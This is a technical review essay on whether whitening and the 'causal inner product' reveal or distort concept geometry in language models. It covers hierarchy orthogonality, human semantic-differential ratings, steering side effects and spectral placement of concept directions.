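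Only departures from the baseline are evidence about the model. Park and colleagues' earlier heatmap for LLaMA-2 shows many right angles, but whitening would produce these for most lists of words. The overlaps among the language pairs do depart from the baseline, although where two pairs share a language, part of the overlap follows from arithmetic. Arithmetic does not explain the unexpected overlaps between similar languages that Marinov and colleagues emphasised.

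### What the controls rule out

Park, the first author of the hierarchy paper, agreed in an online reply that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, but disputed the example of sadness and joy. Golechha and colleagues had expected these opposites to have a negative cosine, but their plot seemed to show them as orthogonal. Park pointed out that the plot had no vector for joy, only vectors for sadness and for emotions in general. With the same word lists, Park obtained a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and "sadness minus joy".

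The plot's caption was wrong to claim a right angle, since the cosine is 0.68. That value is weak evidence of anything more, because two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The cosine of 0.22 is more informative because it is ten times the baseline, which is about the same for averages of unrelated words as for single words. The two vectors plausibly overlap because both concepts are emotions, but some of the overlap could come from all the words being ordinary English words in a vocabulary full of other languages and fragments of code. The positive cosine doesn't prevent steering from sadness to joy, because that uses the difference between the two vectors.

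Park and colleagues added three controls. The simplest replaces each concept's parent with a random concept. With random parents, the cosine between the parent and "child minus parent" was far from zero, which they took to show that high dimensions alone do not produce the result. Lee and colleagues object that this contrast is almost trivial. A random parent r is nearly orthogonal to the child c, so

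r·(c − r) ≈ −‖r‖²,

which is negative simply because r has a length. With equal lengths, the cosine would be about −0.71.

Their objection explains the result for random parents but not for true ones. If everything were orthogonal, true parents would also give about −0.71. They give about 0, which requires the child's vector to contain a full copy of the parent's. So the control rules out general orthogonality as the whole explanation, but the copy could still come from words shared by the child's and parent's lists, as in the six-token example.

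A second control tests this by shuffling the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might get the vector for "France". The word lists remain nested, but the vectors no longer match the meanings. The parent–child cosines were still near zero. Park and colleagues explain this with the same arithmetic as above. If all token vectors are orthogonal with squared length d, and the parent has N words, then the parent's average has squared length d/N. Its inner product with the average of any subset of those words is also d/N, so nesting alone makes the difference between the two averages orthogonal to the parent's average, as in the theorem.

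For the third control, Park and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 70% of each concept's words, so a parent concept's words no longer included all of its child's. The cosines stayed near zero with the real vectors but became clearly negative with shuffled ones. They stress that a value such as −0.2 is far from trivial in so many dimensions.

The drop is about as large as the arithmetic predicts. Using only 70% of the words raises the squared length of the parent's average to d/(0.7N), but its expected inner product with the child's average remains d/N. The cosine should then be about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.16 if it has four times as many. Real animal words avoid this drop because they share a component that is present in any 70% of them.

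| Test | Gemma's own vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of new words onto the concept's vector | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Cosine of parent with "child minus parent", all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same cosine, separate 70% samples | Near 0 | Clearly negative |
| Cosine between siblings, such as mammal and bird | Often positive | Near 0 |

The first row is the best answer to the objection. A vector estimated from a list of nonsense words fits the words used to estimate it but fails on other words from the same list. Gemma's vector for a WordNet category generally works on new words, so most of these categories correspond to something in the trained matrix. However, shuffling the whole vocabulary also removes differences in language and word frequency, so a stricter control would shuffle only among English nouns.

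The third row supports a more limited conclusion than the theorem. If each vector is a plain average and the children divide up all of the parent's words, the parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, weighted by their numbers of words. The inner products of the parent with each "child minus parent", weighted the same way, must then sum to zero, whatever the vectors are. Park and colleagues' estimates are close to plain averages, so values around zero were likely for any categories that have real shared components. The data also show that the values for individual children are close to zero, which averaging does not guarantee. This means that the vectors for mammals and birds have about the same component along the vector for animals.

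The positive cosines between siblings clearly depart from the baseline. This similarity is something Gemma learned, and the orthogonality theorem doesn't explain it. Park and colleagues say that their theory predicts it because "mammal" and "bird" both contain the vector for "animal", but two vectors can share a component and still be orthogonal. In the uncentred example, "lant" and "nant" both contain the vector for "blegg", but the parts that distinguish them point partly in opposite directions, which cancels the shared vector's contribution to the cosine.

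### Hierarchies from word counts

Word statistics may explain it. Nava and Wyart, in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. For two words i and j, they compare the probability Pᵢⱼ of finding them near each other with the probability PᵢPⱼ expected by chance:

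Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

This is positive if the words appear together more often than chance. Earlier research had shown that word2vec, the method from the second 2013 paper by Mikolov and colleagues, learns vectors whose inner products approximate these numbers. In English Wikipedia, Nava and Wyart found that the average of M falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps d between two words in the hierarchy:

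f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d).

They then assume that M depends only on this distance and derive the geometry for a regular tree. In one such tree, "organism" splits into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Swapping the plant and animal branches doesn't change any of the distances. Because of this symmetry, the eigenvectors of M can be chosen so that each either varies only with depth or contrasts the two branches below a single word.

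Nava and Wyart prove that if f is positive and decreasing, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the same sign for every word. Under the same condition, they prove that contrasts higher in the tree have larger leading eigenvalues than those lower down. With the fitted f, the leading eigenvalue is about 2.7 for plants against animals and 1.8 for birds against fish. The vectors therefore vary more between the broad groups than between the narrow ones. The orthogonality theorem does not imply this ordering of the splits.

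To test it, they sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word, and compared the leading eigenvectors predicted by f with the actual ones. The vectors came from Gemma's whitened unembedding matrix and from a word2vec-style factorisation of the Wikipedia counts. Both matched the prediction better than vectors shuffled across the vocabulary, and better than a stricter control that kept each tree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions. The match therefore does not come merely from the 15 words being related. Only 21 starting words had enough descendants for such trees, but 144 had enough for trees of seven words, and for most of those the match was still better than the stricter control's.

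Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' parent–child test on artificial vectors built from f, using no language model and no text beyond the counts used to fit f. The cosines were again close to zero, and random parents again gave values far from zero. The comparison with random parents adds little, for the reason Lee and colleagues gave. The near-zero cosines show that the pattern can arise without a mechanism in the model specific to hierarchies.

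This does not prove that co-occurrence produced the pattern in Gemma, since the theory describes word2vec and not the training of a transformer. It also does not contradict Park and colleagues, who derived what ideal concept vectors would look like if they existed and did not try to explain why a model would learn them. Even if the structure came from word counts, a model could still use it.

Nava and Wyart's test without whitening is the most direct evidence on whether the structure belongs to the model. When they only centred Gemma's unembedding vectors, the order of splits from broad to narrow still matched the prediction much better than either control did. The order also appeared in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, though much more weakly. It remained after whitening in the main test because whitening equalises variance over the whole vocabulary, and 15 chosen words can still vary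 more in some directions than in others. The parent–child right angles, by contrast, disappeared when Park and colleagues didn't whiten the vectors.

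## Does whitening separate related meanings or distort them?

Whitening can both separate related meanings and distort them. It shrinks components that many concepts share, such as the general goodness in "kind", "soft" and "beautiful". That can help a researcher change one of these concepts alone, but it can also make the vectors a worse match for how people judge words. Related concepts may still overlap after whitening, as sadness and joy did in Gemma-2B, so the amount of distortion depends on how much meaning the lost overlap contained.

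### Overlap in people's judgements

Psychologists have studied this kind of overlap since the 1950s with the semantic differential, a survey in which people rate words on scales between opposites, such as soft to hard. When people rate something as soft, they also tend to rate it as kind. In many countries, three factors capture much of the variation in the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

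Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the embedding matrices of language models have a similar structure. Their human data came from an online survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. From the survey's 360 words and 40 scales, they kept the 301 words that the models store as single tokens and the 28 scales that were distinct and reliable enough. They computed a direction for each scale from ten antonym pairs, and scored each word by the cosine between its embedding and that direction. They ran the main analysis on Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B, and repeated it on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

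The Gemma scores had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with the human ratings, depending on the scale. The patterns for Llama and Qwen were similar but somewhat weaker. These correlations are high for a method that uses only a model's initial vectors, before any layer has processed the word.

The scales also overlapped in much the same way as they do for people. In Gemma 3 12B, many pairs of scale directions were almost orthogonal, with cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Across all pairs, these cosines had a correlation of 0.76 with the survey correlations between the same scales. Uneven variance can raise cosines in general, but it wouldn't by itself make them highest for the scales that people link.

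Kozlowski and colleagues then looked for the three factors. The first three principal components held 40 to 55% of the variance in the words' scores, compared with about 11% if the 28 scales were unrelated. The first component was clearly evaluation in both the models and the survey. The second ran from words like "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army" in the survey, but in Gemma it ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", which is closer to vividness than to power.

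Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis on hidden layers of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and found the overlap there too. For each word, they averaged activations over prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, so they could use all 360 words, including those that span several tokens. On some of the 32 scales, the correlation with human ratings exceeded 0.8.

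### Why whitening lowered the match with people

Kozlowski and colleagues also whitened the embeddings with Σ^(−1/2), following Park and colleagues, and scored the words again. The average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. An average of 0.5, for example, would have dropped to 0.4.

They argue that people draw on shared meaning when they rate words, and that whitening removes it. The earlier diag(9, 1) example, in which whitening made (3, 1) and (3, −1) orthogonal, shows how this could happen. Suppose these two vectors are the directions from cruel to kind and from hard to soft. The first coordinate is general goodness, and the second distinguishes good character from pleasant texture. A word one standard deviation above average in goodness alone is at (3, 0), and a word one standard deviation above average on the second coordinate alone is at (0, 1). Before whitening, their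 cosines with the kindness direction are 0.95 and 0.32. After whitening, both are 0.71, so general goodness counts no more than the narrower quality. If people rate good things as kind almost automatically, the whitened scores will match their ratings less closely.

Noise could produce the same drop, because whitening magnifies errors in low-variance directions. Yokoi and colleagues warn that the vectors of rare words are often far from converged even after long training, and a direction computed from only ten antonym pairs also contains random error. Kozlowski and colleagues don't report results for whitening with regularisation or frequency weighting, either of which would help show whether the drop comes from lost meaning or added noise. If a milder form of whitening restored the correlation and still kept the scales further apart, noise would be the better explanation.

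They also don't report the cosines between the scales after whitening. Their data therefore show that whitening made individual words' scores less human-like, but not directly that it pulled related scales apart. Three different measures of overlap are easy to confuse here. For two directions d₁ and d₂, up to scaling, they are:

| Measure of overlap | Formula | Value for (3, 1) and (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
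| Correlation between the two scores across the vocabulary | d₁ᵀΣd₂ | 0.98 |
| Ordinary cosine | d₁ᵀd₂ | 0.8 |
| Cosine after whitening | d₁ᵀΣ⁻¹d₂ | 0 |

The correlation in the first row gives the most weight to high-variance directions, and the whitened cosine gives them the least. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the correlation and the ordinary cosine with the survey, and both matched it well, the correlation at 0.73 over the full vocabulary and 0.82 over the survey's words. (They also divided each word's score by the length of its vector, while the formula for the correlation uses a plain dot product.) Park and colleagues base their theory on the whitened cosine, which nobody has yet compared with the survey.

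### Moving a word along one scale

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the model uses the overlap, since a correlation with a survey doesn't show this. They changed the embedding of a word such as "winter" and asked the model whether it associates the word more with, say, "kind" or "cruel". They began the answer for the model so that the next token had to be one of the two. They then scaled the probabilities of the two words to sum to 1 and averaged the results over ten antonym pairs and both orders of the options.

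The researchers shifted a word's embedding along one scale's direction, such as ugly to beautiful, by 0.35 times the embedding's length, then scaled the result back to the original length. Preliminary tests had suggested that a shift of this size left the model coherent and the word's basic meaning intact. They then measured the change in the model's answers on each of the other scales.

Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind. Off-target effects like this generally grew with the cosine between the two scales. In the 1B model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The effects were smaller in the 12B and 27B models but followed the same pattern.

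The geometry predicts this pattern at the input. For a word that starts out orthogonal to both scales, the push raises its cosine with the beauty direction from 0 to 0.33. If the kindness direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the beauty direction, the word's cosine with the kindness direction rises to 0.3 × 0.33 ≈ 0.10. The experiment shows that roughly the same proportion remains after all the layers between the embedding and the answer. But an accidental overlap between two directions would cause the same spillover as a meaningful one, so the evidence that the overlap is meaningful comes from the match with the survey.

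In the follow-up, Kozlowski and Boutyline steered hidden layers and found much smaller off-target effects in Llama 3.1 70B than in Llama 3.2 3B. The intended effects were also smaller, by roughly a factor of ten, so steering changed the larger model less overall. The smaller off-target effects therefore don't necessarily mean that concepts are more separate in larger models.

All of this steering took place in the original space. Kozlowski and colleagues accept that whitening reduces off-target effects, but they did not test it on their scales, and the obvious way of doing so would change little. Suppose one whitens a word's vector w with a matrix W, adds a multiple c of the whitened direction Wd, and then undoes the whitening:

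W⁻¹(Ww + cWd) = w + cd.

This is the same intervention as before, except that if d is an average of differences scaled to length one, whitening changes how much each antonym pair counts. The formula from Park and colleagues gives a different vector, Σ⁻¹d, but they derived it for the context embedding at the end of the model. Kozlowski and colleagues changed a word's vector at the start of the model, where the intervention requires a pattern and Σ⁻¹d would be a filter.

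The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Neither tested whether adding Σ⁻¹d to the context embedding would make "beautiful" more likely than "ugly" without also making "kind" more likely than "cruel". It is also unknown how natural the resulting text would be.

### Should a more beautiful winter also be kinder?

Kozlowski and colleagues regard the overlap as part of what the words mean. They cite a 1986 argument by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that overlapping representations let a network generalise automatically. If "kind" and "gentle" share a component, then whatever the network learns about kind people applies in part to gentle ones. Orthogonal vectors would not provide this benefit. On this view, shifting "winter" towards "beautiful" should also shift it somewhat towards "kind", and a method that prevents this distorts the concept of beauty.

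The opposing view is that the overlap is a correlation in the vocabulary that an intervention should not reproduce. Beauty and kindness are plausibly causally separable, since beautiful things can be cruel and kind things can be ugly. On this view, a researcher who steers a model toward beauty and also moves it toward kindness has made an unintended change.

The survey doesn't establish which view is right, because it shows only that words rated high for beauty also tend to be rated high for kindness. It doesn't show how people would rate a word for kindness if only its beauty changed. To test that, researchers could ask people to rate "a beautiful winter" and "an ugly winter" for kindness. If the ratings differed about as much as the model's answers do after steering, the off-target effect would be part of ordinary meaning. If they barely differed, the effect would be an error.

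Researchers who want to predict human ratings should keep the overlap between related concepts, since whitening made the predictions worse, but those who want to change one concept alone have a reason to remove it. In the two-coordinate example, adding (3, 1) to the context embedding raises the log-odds of "kind" over "cruel" by 10 and of "soft" over "hard" by 8. Adding (5/3, 5), which is five times Σ⁻¹(3, 1), also raises the log-odds of "kind" over "cruel" by 10 but leaves those of "soft" over "hard" unchanged. If the direction from bad to good is (3, 0), the second vector also raises the log-odds of "good" over "bad" by only 5, compared with 9 for the first. The covariance matrix can't determine whether kindness with less general goodness still counts as kindness, because that depends on what the word means.

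The distinction matters for chatbots because users may want a warm assistant that doesn't flatter them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that the directions for warmth and sycophancy overlap. Even after making them orthogonal, it found almost no training examples in the region for warm but not sycophantic text, probably because some examples showed both traits when each was supposed to show only one. The overlap comes at least partly from the examples, and few people would want an intervention to preserve it.

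Removing all overlap can make steering less effective, though. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that steering worked substantially less well after the directions for five personality traits were made orthogonal. It suggests that the altered directions had left the region of activations the model normally uses. Part of the loss comes from shortening the vectors. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, removing everything the first shares with the second leaves the first with only 60% of its length, since √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Some overlaps may be too small to justify this loss. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be nervous also made it more careless, but the increase in carelessness was only 18% as large as the increase in nervousness.

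Cosines also predict off-target effects much less well outside word ratings. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness, and had another model score the text on 67 behaviours. Steering had a significant off-target effect in 33 to 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested. The ordinary cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of five alternatives explained 23%. Whitened cosines predicted the effects best on two Gemma models and ordinary cosines did on Qwen2.5-7B, so neither measure is consistently better.

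No cosine could have predicted the effects very well, because a cosine is the same in both directions, with or without whitening, and the effects often depended on which behaviour the researchers steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this. The neat relationship that Kozlowski and colleagues found may depend on their narrow test, a choice between two adjectives for a single word.

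### What whitening does on other tasks

Other researchers have tested whitening on tasks that measure different things. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) applied it to sentence vectors and compared the similarity of each pair with human ratings. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) also tested it on sentence classification. Ono and colleagues used it in the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures, for example, whether words for musical instruments are closer to pleasant words than words for weapons are.

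| Task and model | What the score measures | Without whitening | With whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity, BERT-large (*WhiteningBERT*) | Agreement with people on which sentences are alike | 61.8 | 68.2 |
| Sentence similarity, T5-large (*WhiteningBERT*) | The same | 39.4 | 67.6 |
| Classification, BERT (Forooghi and colleagues) | Share of correct labels | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Classification, LLaMA (Forooghi and colleagues) | The same | 81.5% | 66.2% |
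| Instruments and weapons, GPT-2 (Ono and colleagues) | How much more pleasant instruments are, in standard deviations | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| Instruments and weapons, a RoBERTa sentence model (Ono and colleagues) | The same | 1.47 | 0.15 |

Whitening improved results on sentence similarity but worsened them on the 28 scales, though both tests measure agreement with human judgments. One likely reason is that sentence vectors from models like BERT crowd into a narrow cone, which centring corrects. In Kozlowski and colleagues' test, a large mean would add about the same amount to every word's score on a scale, which hardly affects a correlation. Whitening therefore had less to correct there, so the harm it did was easier to see.

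Whether whitening improves sentence similarity also depends on the model. Forooghi and colleagues confirmed the gains for BERT and also found them for LLaMA, but whitening made an OpenAI embedding model worse. They suspect that whitening helps only models that haven't been fine-tuned to produce good sentence vectors. Such fine-tuning may already have removed the crowding.

In the association tests, whitening had both effects on the same task. People reliably find instruments more pleasant than weapons, so a good measure should give a clearly positive score. GPT-2's vectors gave a negative score until Ono and colleagues whitened them. In the RoBERTa model, which had already been trained to distinguish sentences, whitening almost erased a correct association. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that whitening reveals meaning, or with a general rule that it destroys meaning.

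Tests of social bias have no correct score to compare with. Of the 12 results that lost statistical significance after whitening, eight came from tests of whether European-American names are closer than African-American names to pleasant words. In GloVe, the effect in one of these tests fell from 0.95 to 0.24. Ono and colleagues interpret such drops as correcting a measurement error. But if the model learned a real association from its training text, and that association lies along a high-variance direction, whitening would hide a bias the model still has.

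Classification gives the clearest evidence against whitening. Forooghi and colleagues tested eight models on seven datasets, and whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of the 56 comparisons. Whitening is reversible and their main classifier was linear, so any linear classifier for the original vectors has an exact equivalent for the whitened ones. Whitening therefore can't have removed the information, and must have changed which classifier the training found. With limited data, training tends to rely on high-variance directions, where a small weight already has a large effect on the output. This helps if those directions carry the labels, as a general good–bad direction would for reviews, but whitening removes the advantage by giving every direction the same variance.

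The size of the dataset probably matters too. Forooghi and colleagues computed the covariance from the same sentences that they whitened. Their set of customer reviews has 3,777 sentences, fewer than LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions. With so few sentences, full whitening makes them all equally far apart, as it did with the six tokens in the bleggs example, and a new review is no closer to reviews with the same label than to others. LLaMA lost about 30 percentage points on this set and on a set of 5,956 questions, but only 11 on 10,664 movie reviews. BERT, with 768 dimensions, lost between two and four points on all three. Having too few sentences per dimension may therefore account for much of LLaMA's loss, though probably not for all of BERT's. It can't explain the 20% drop on the 28 scales, because a model's vocabulary has far more tokens than dimensions.

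Whitening worked better when the aim was to split vectors into parts. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* trained an autoencoder with 2,048 broad features, each with 32 narrower ones beneath it, on Gemma 2-2B's unembedding vectors. Without whitening, the autoencoder's features made no sense. With whitening, it represented "Queen" mainly through features for kings, for women and for words that start with "qu". The feature for kings was the strongest, so whitening had not erased the relation between "Queen" and "King".

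The training objective here rewards rebuilding each vector from a few features, and doesn't require the angles between features to match human judgement. The method also doesn't always need whitening. In the paper's main experiments, the same design learned sensible hierarchies from a billion residual-stream vectors that were scaled to unit length but not whitened. For instance, a broad feature for marriage had narrower features under it for divorce and engagement.

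Whitening hardly changes some measurements. Toro-Hernández, Vieira Filho and Cabral-Carvalho (2026), in *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space*, studied how people move from one idea to the next when they list animals, swear words or the properties of an object. They represented the list as a vector after each new item and measured, among other things, the length of each step from one vector to the next. Whitening the vectors left the measures nearly identical for lists of about 20 items and caused small changes in no consistent direction for lists of about five. The measures are used to compare groups of people, such as patients with Parkinson's disease and healthy volunteers, so whitening matters only if it affects one group's steps more than another's. One measure, entropy, depends only on which of a person's steps are longer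 than that person's median step, so whitening can change every distance without affecting entropy if the same steps stay above the median.

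## Does whitening work through the directions it finds or only through rescaling?

Acharya and colleagues tested whether whitening helps through its directions or only through rescaling. They used whitened vectors to carry concepts from one language to another, then repeated the task with the same amounts of stretching applied along random directions. Both versions did about as well as no whitening, so neither the directions nor the rescaling helped on this task. While looking for the reason, they found that concept directions from activations and from word pairs tend to lie at opposite ends of the vocabulary's spread. The theory behind whitening roughly predicts this pattern.

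### The matched-spectrum test

To test whether the directions matter, one can keep the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which determine how much whitening stretches, and replace the eigenvectors with random ones. If Σ = UΛUᵀ, the randomised matrix is

Σ_random = QΛQᵀ

where Q is a random rotation. In the earlier example, whitening with diag(9, 1) gave (3, 1) and (3, −1) a cosine of 0. Turning the eigenvectors by 45 degrees gives the matrix [[5, 4], [4, 5]], which also has the eigenvalues 9 and 1. Whitening with this matrix gives the same two vectors a cosine of 0.91.

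Acharya and colleagues ran the test on 17 models and four language pairs: English–French, Spanish–German, French–German and French–Spanish. They whitened the vectors for both languages and computed the rotation that best maps one set onto the other. Whitening with the real matrix beat computing the rotation without whitening 50.3% of the time. Whitening with the random matrix beat it 51.0% of the time, and a test of whether the real matrix did better than the random one gave p = 0.95.

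They conclude that whitening acts as a kind of regularisation, and that its effect comes from the rescaling rather than the specific directions. But whitening beats the plain method only half the time, so there is no improvement to explain if we count wins and ignore their size.

The random version is also a weaker control than it looks. Averaged over all rotations, its inverse covariance is

average of QΛ⁻¹Qᵀ = (tr Λ⁻¹ / d) × I.

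This average is a multiple of the identity matrix, so it leaves every cosine unchanged. In two dimensions, a single random rotation can be far from the average, as the cosine of 0.91 shows. In thousands of dimensions, it is usually close, unless a few tiny eigenvalues dominate. Random whitening should therefore behave much like no whitening, with a win rate near 50%. The 50.3% win rate for whitening with the real eigenvectors is more informative, because this whitening can change angles a lot, and here it helped about as often as it hurt.

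The result is evidence against a large, consistent advantage for the causal inner product in moving concepts between languages. It doesn't test whether Σ⁻¹ turns a word direction into a good steering vector, which is what the theory was built for. The theory also gives little reason to expect a gain on this task, because Park and colleagues assume that a gender direction points the same way in every language. Such a direction would need no translation, with or without whitening.

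The regularisation term, which Acharya and colleagues set to 0.1, may also matter. If that is an absolute number and most eigenvalues are far smaller, even the real version of whitening rescales nearly all directions by about the same factor. That alone would make all three methods tie.

### Where concept directions lie

The failed test led Acharya and colleagues to ask how concept directions are placed relative to the eigenvectors of the vocabulary covariance. Take a concept direction v of length one, and sort the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The squared component (v·uᵢ)² is the share of v's energy along uᵢ, and these shares sum to 1. One then plots two running totals against each other:

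E(k) = Σ (v·uᵢ)² and V(k) = Σ λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d), with both sums running from i = 1 to k.

E(k) is the share of the direction's energy in the top k eigenvectors, and V(k) is their share of the vocabulary's variance. Plotting E(k) against V(k) gives a curve, which is a diagonal line if the two always match. The Gini deviation is the signed area between the curve and the diagonal. It is positive if the direction leans towards high-variance eigenvectors and negative if it leans towards low-variance ones. A second measure, the spectral centre of mass, locates the middle of the energy on the V axis. A value near 1 means the direction lies mostly among low-variance eigenvectors.

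For mean differences of activations, the Gini deviation was negative in all 17 models and averaged −0.282. For differences between word pairs in the unembedding matrix, it averaged +0.090 over the 11 models with suitable single-token pairs. The deviation for concept directions became more negative early in the network, going from −0.009 at the embedding layer to −0.171 after the first transformer layer. It was −0.295 halfway through and −0.277 at the end.

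Acharya and colleagues call this a dual geometry and suggest that models rotate meaning into low-variance directions as they process text. The formula λ_W = Σ⁻¹γ_W offers a simpler explanation for the last layer. It divides a word direction's component along each eigenvector of Σ by the corresponding eigenvalue, which shifts energy towards low-variance directions. With Σ = diag(9, 1), the word direction (3, 1) has 90% of its energy in the high-variance coordinate, the same as that coordinate's share of the variance. The matching steering vector, (1/3, 1), has 90% of its energy in the low-variance coordinate.

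The study that found the causal inner product was not useful in translation also found a pattern consistent with it. The match is only qualitative, and other mechanisms could push activations the same way. A sharper test would check whether the mean difference at the last layer aligns more closely with Σ⁻¹γ_W than with the version that uses random eigenvectors.

### What whitening does to each kind of direction

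Whitening spreads the energy of word directions more evenly across coordinates but makes the energy of activation directions less even. The table continues the example and shows the share of each vector's energy in the high-variance coordinate.

| Vector | Original | Multiplied by Σ^(−1/2) | Multiplied by Σ^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word direction (3, 1) | 90% | 50% | 99% |
| Activation direction (1/3, 1) | 10% | 1% | 50% |

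The usual whitening matrix, Σ^(−1/2), turns the word direction into (1, 1), but it turns the activation direction into (1/9, 1), which is almost entirely in the low-variance coordinate. The matrix suited to context vectors, Σ^(1/2), turns the activation direction into (1, 1) as well. Park and colleagues' inner product unifies the two spaces in the sense that the two directions coincide after each kind of vector undergoes its own transformation.

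Acharya and colleagues suggest that their finding may help explain why whitening improves sentence vectors, since whitening amplifies the directions where concepts lie. The link is loose because *WhiteningBERT* and similar studies used the covariance of the sentence vectors themselves, whose low-variance directions may differ from those of the vocabulary.

### How much of the pattern is specific to concepts

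Random vectors also score below zero, so zero is the wrong baseline for the activation results. A random vector has about equal energy along every eigenvector, so E(k) is about k/d. V(k) rises faster because the largest eigenvalues come first. With Σ = diag(9, 1), the first coordinate holds 90% of the variance but on average 50% of a random vector's energy, so the curve lies below the diagonal.

Random vectors in the nine Qwen models had Gini deviations from −0.161 to −0.207, which weakens one of the supporting results. Linear probes on Qwen2.5-3B averaged −0.185, with a very small p-value when tested against zero, but random vectors in the same model averaged −0.175.

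Mean differences do better against this baseline. They lay further towards the low-variance end than random directions of the same length in 13 of the 17 models, by 0.082 on average, which is less than a third of the size of the headline figure of −0.282. The centre of mass shows that this gap is uneven.

| Model | Gini deviation, concepts | Centre of mass, concepts | Centre of mass, random |
|---|---|---|---|
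| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.272 | 0.973 | 0.735 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −0.389 | 0.964 | 0.796 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.199 | 0.908 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.159 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.140 | 0.738 | 0.748 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | −0.076 | 0.620 | 0.736 |
| Average of all 17 | −0.282 | 0.926 | 0.758 |

The two Llama 3.2 models show essentially no gap, and OLMoE shows a gap in the opposite direction. More than half of the 17 models are from the Qwen family, so the average depends heavily on one developer's training methods.

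The result for word pairs is clearer. In four models, differences between random tokens scored from −0.07 to −0.12, while concept pairs scored from +0.05 to +0.10.

Some other objections don't matter much. Fifteen added concept categories, such as animals and their young or countries and their languages, gave the same average as the seven meaning-related concepts in the original set. Centring the covariance, as Park and colleagues do, moved the average for the added categories only from −0.278 to −0.288. Weighting tokens by frequency made the effect stronger.

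A harder problem is that the words appeared in isolation, which puts them at the start of a text, where attention sinks usually form. Sinks are tokens that attract a large share of a model's attention without being especially relevant. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) divided the singular vectors of the vocabulary matrices into 20 bands, filtered bands out of a model's intermediate vectors, and found that signals in the low end of the spectrum are responsible for sinks. For the unembedding matrix, these singular vectors are the eigenvectors of the uncentred covariance. If "king" and "queen" differ slightly in how strongly they trigger the sink mechanism, their mean difference will include low-variance components that have nothing to do with gender. Repeating the measurement with words in the middle of sentences would help rule this out.

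It is also unclear whether "low-variance" describes the model or its coordinates. An activation direction and the vocabulary covariance belong to different spaces, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that a general linear change of coordinates does not preserve the leading principal directions. For example, most of these models multiply each coordinate by a learned factor just before the unembedding matrix. Absorbing those factors into the matrix would leave the residual stream and every output unchanged, but it would change the covariance and its eigenvectors, and therefore every score in the table.

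The same paper accepts that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model, but says researchers should show that it is stable across training runs before they generalise from it. Finding the effect in 13 separately trained models is some evidence of this stability, though not for the model families where the effect is weak or absent.

### Do high-variance directions carry grammar?

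Acharya and colleagues propose that grammar occupies the high-variance directions, leaving the quieter ones for meaning. They tested this in two ways.

In the first experiment, they took two components of each of the 27 concept vectors, one along the top tenth of eigenvectors and one along the bottom tenth. They added one or the other at four layers between the middle and the end of the model, at six strengths, and measured perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The table shows the increase in perplexity at one strength per model.

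| Model and strength | High-variance part | Low-variance part |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, 20 | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 | +383% | +223% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1 | +4.6% | +2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 5 | +2.4% | +1.5% |
| Mistral-7B, 1 | +5.6% | +5.1% |

The high-variance part did significantly more damage in every row except Mistral's. However, the table includes only selected strengths. Strong steering badly damaged the models whichever part was added, so Acharya and colleagues counted only settings where each part raised perplexity by less than 1,000%, a rule they chose after seeing the data. Of the 30 settings, 13 met this rule, and seven of those showed a significant difference, always in the same direction. On Qwen2.5-3B, the pattern disappeared at strength 10 and reversed at strength 20, but the rule excluded the strength 20 result because the low-variance part raised perplexity by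 about 197,000%.

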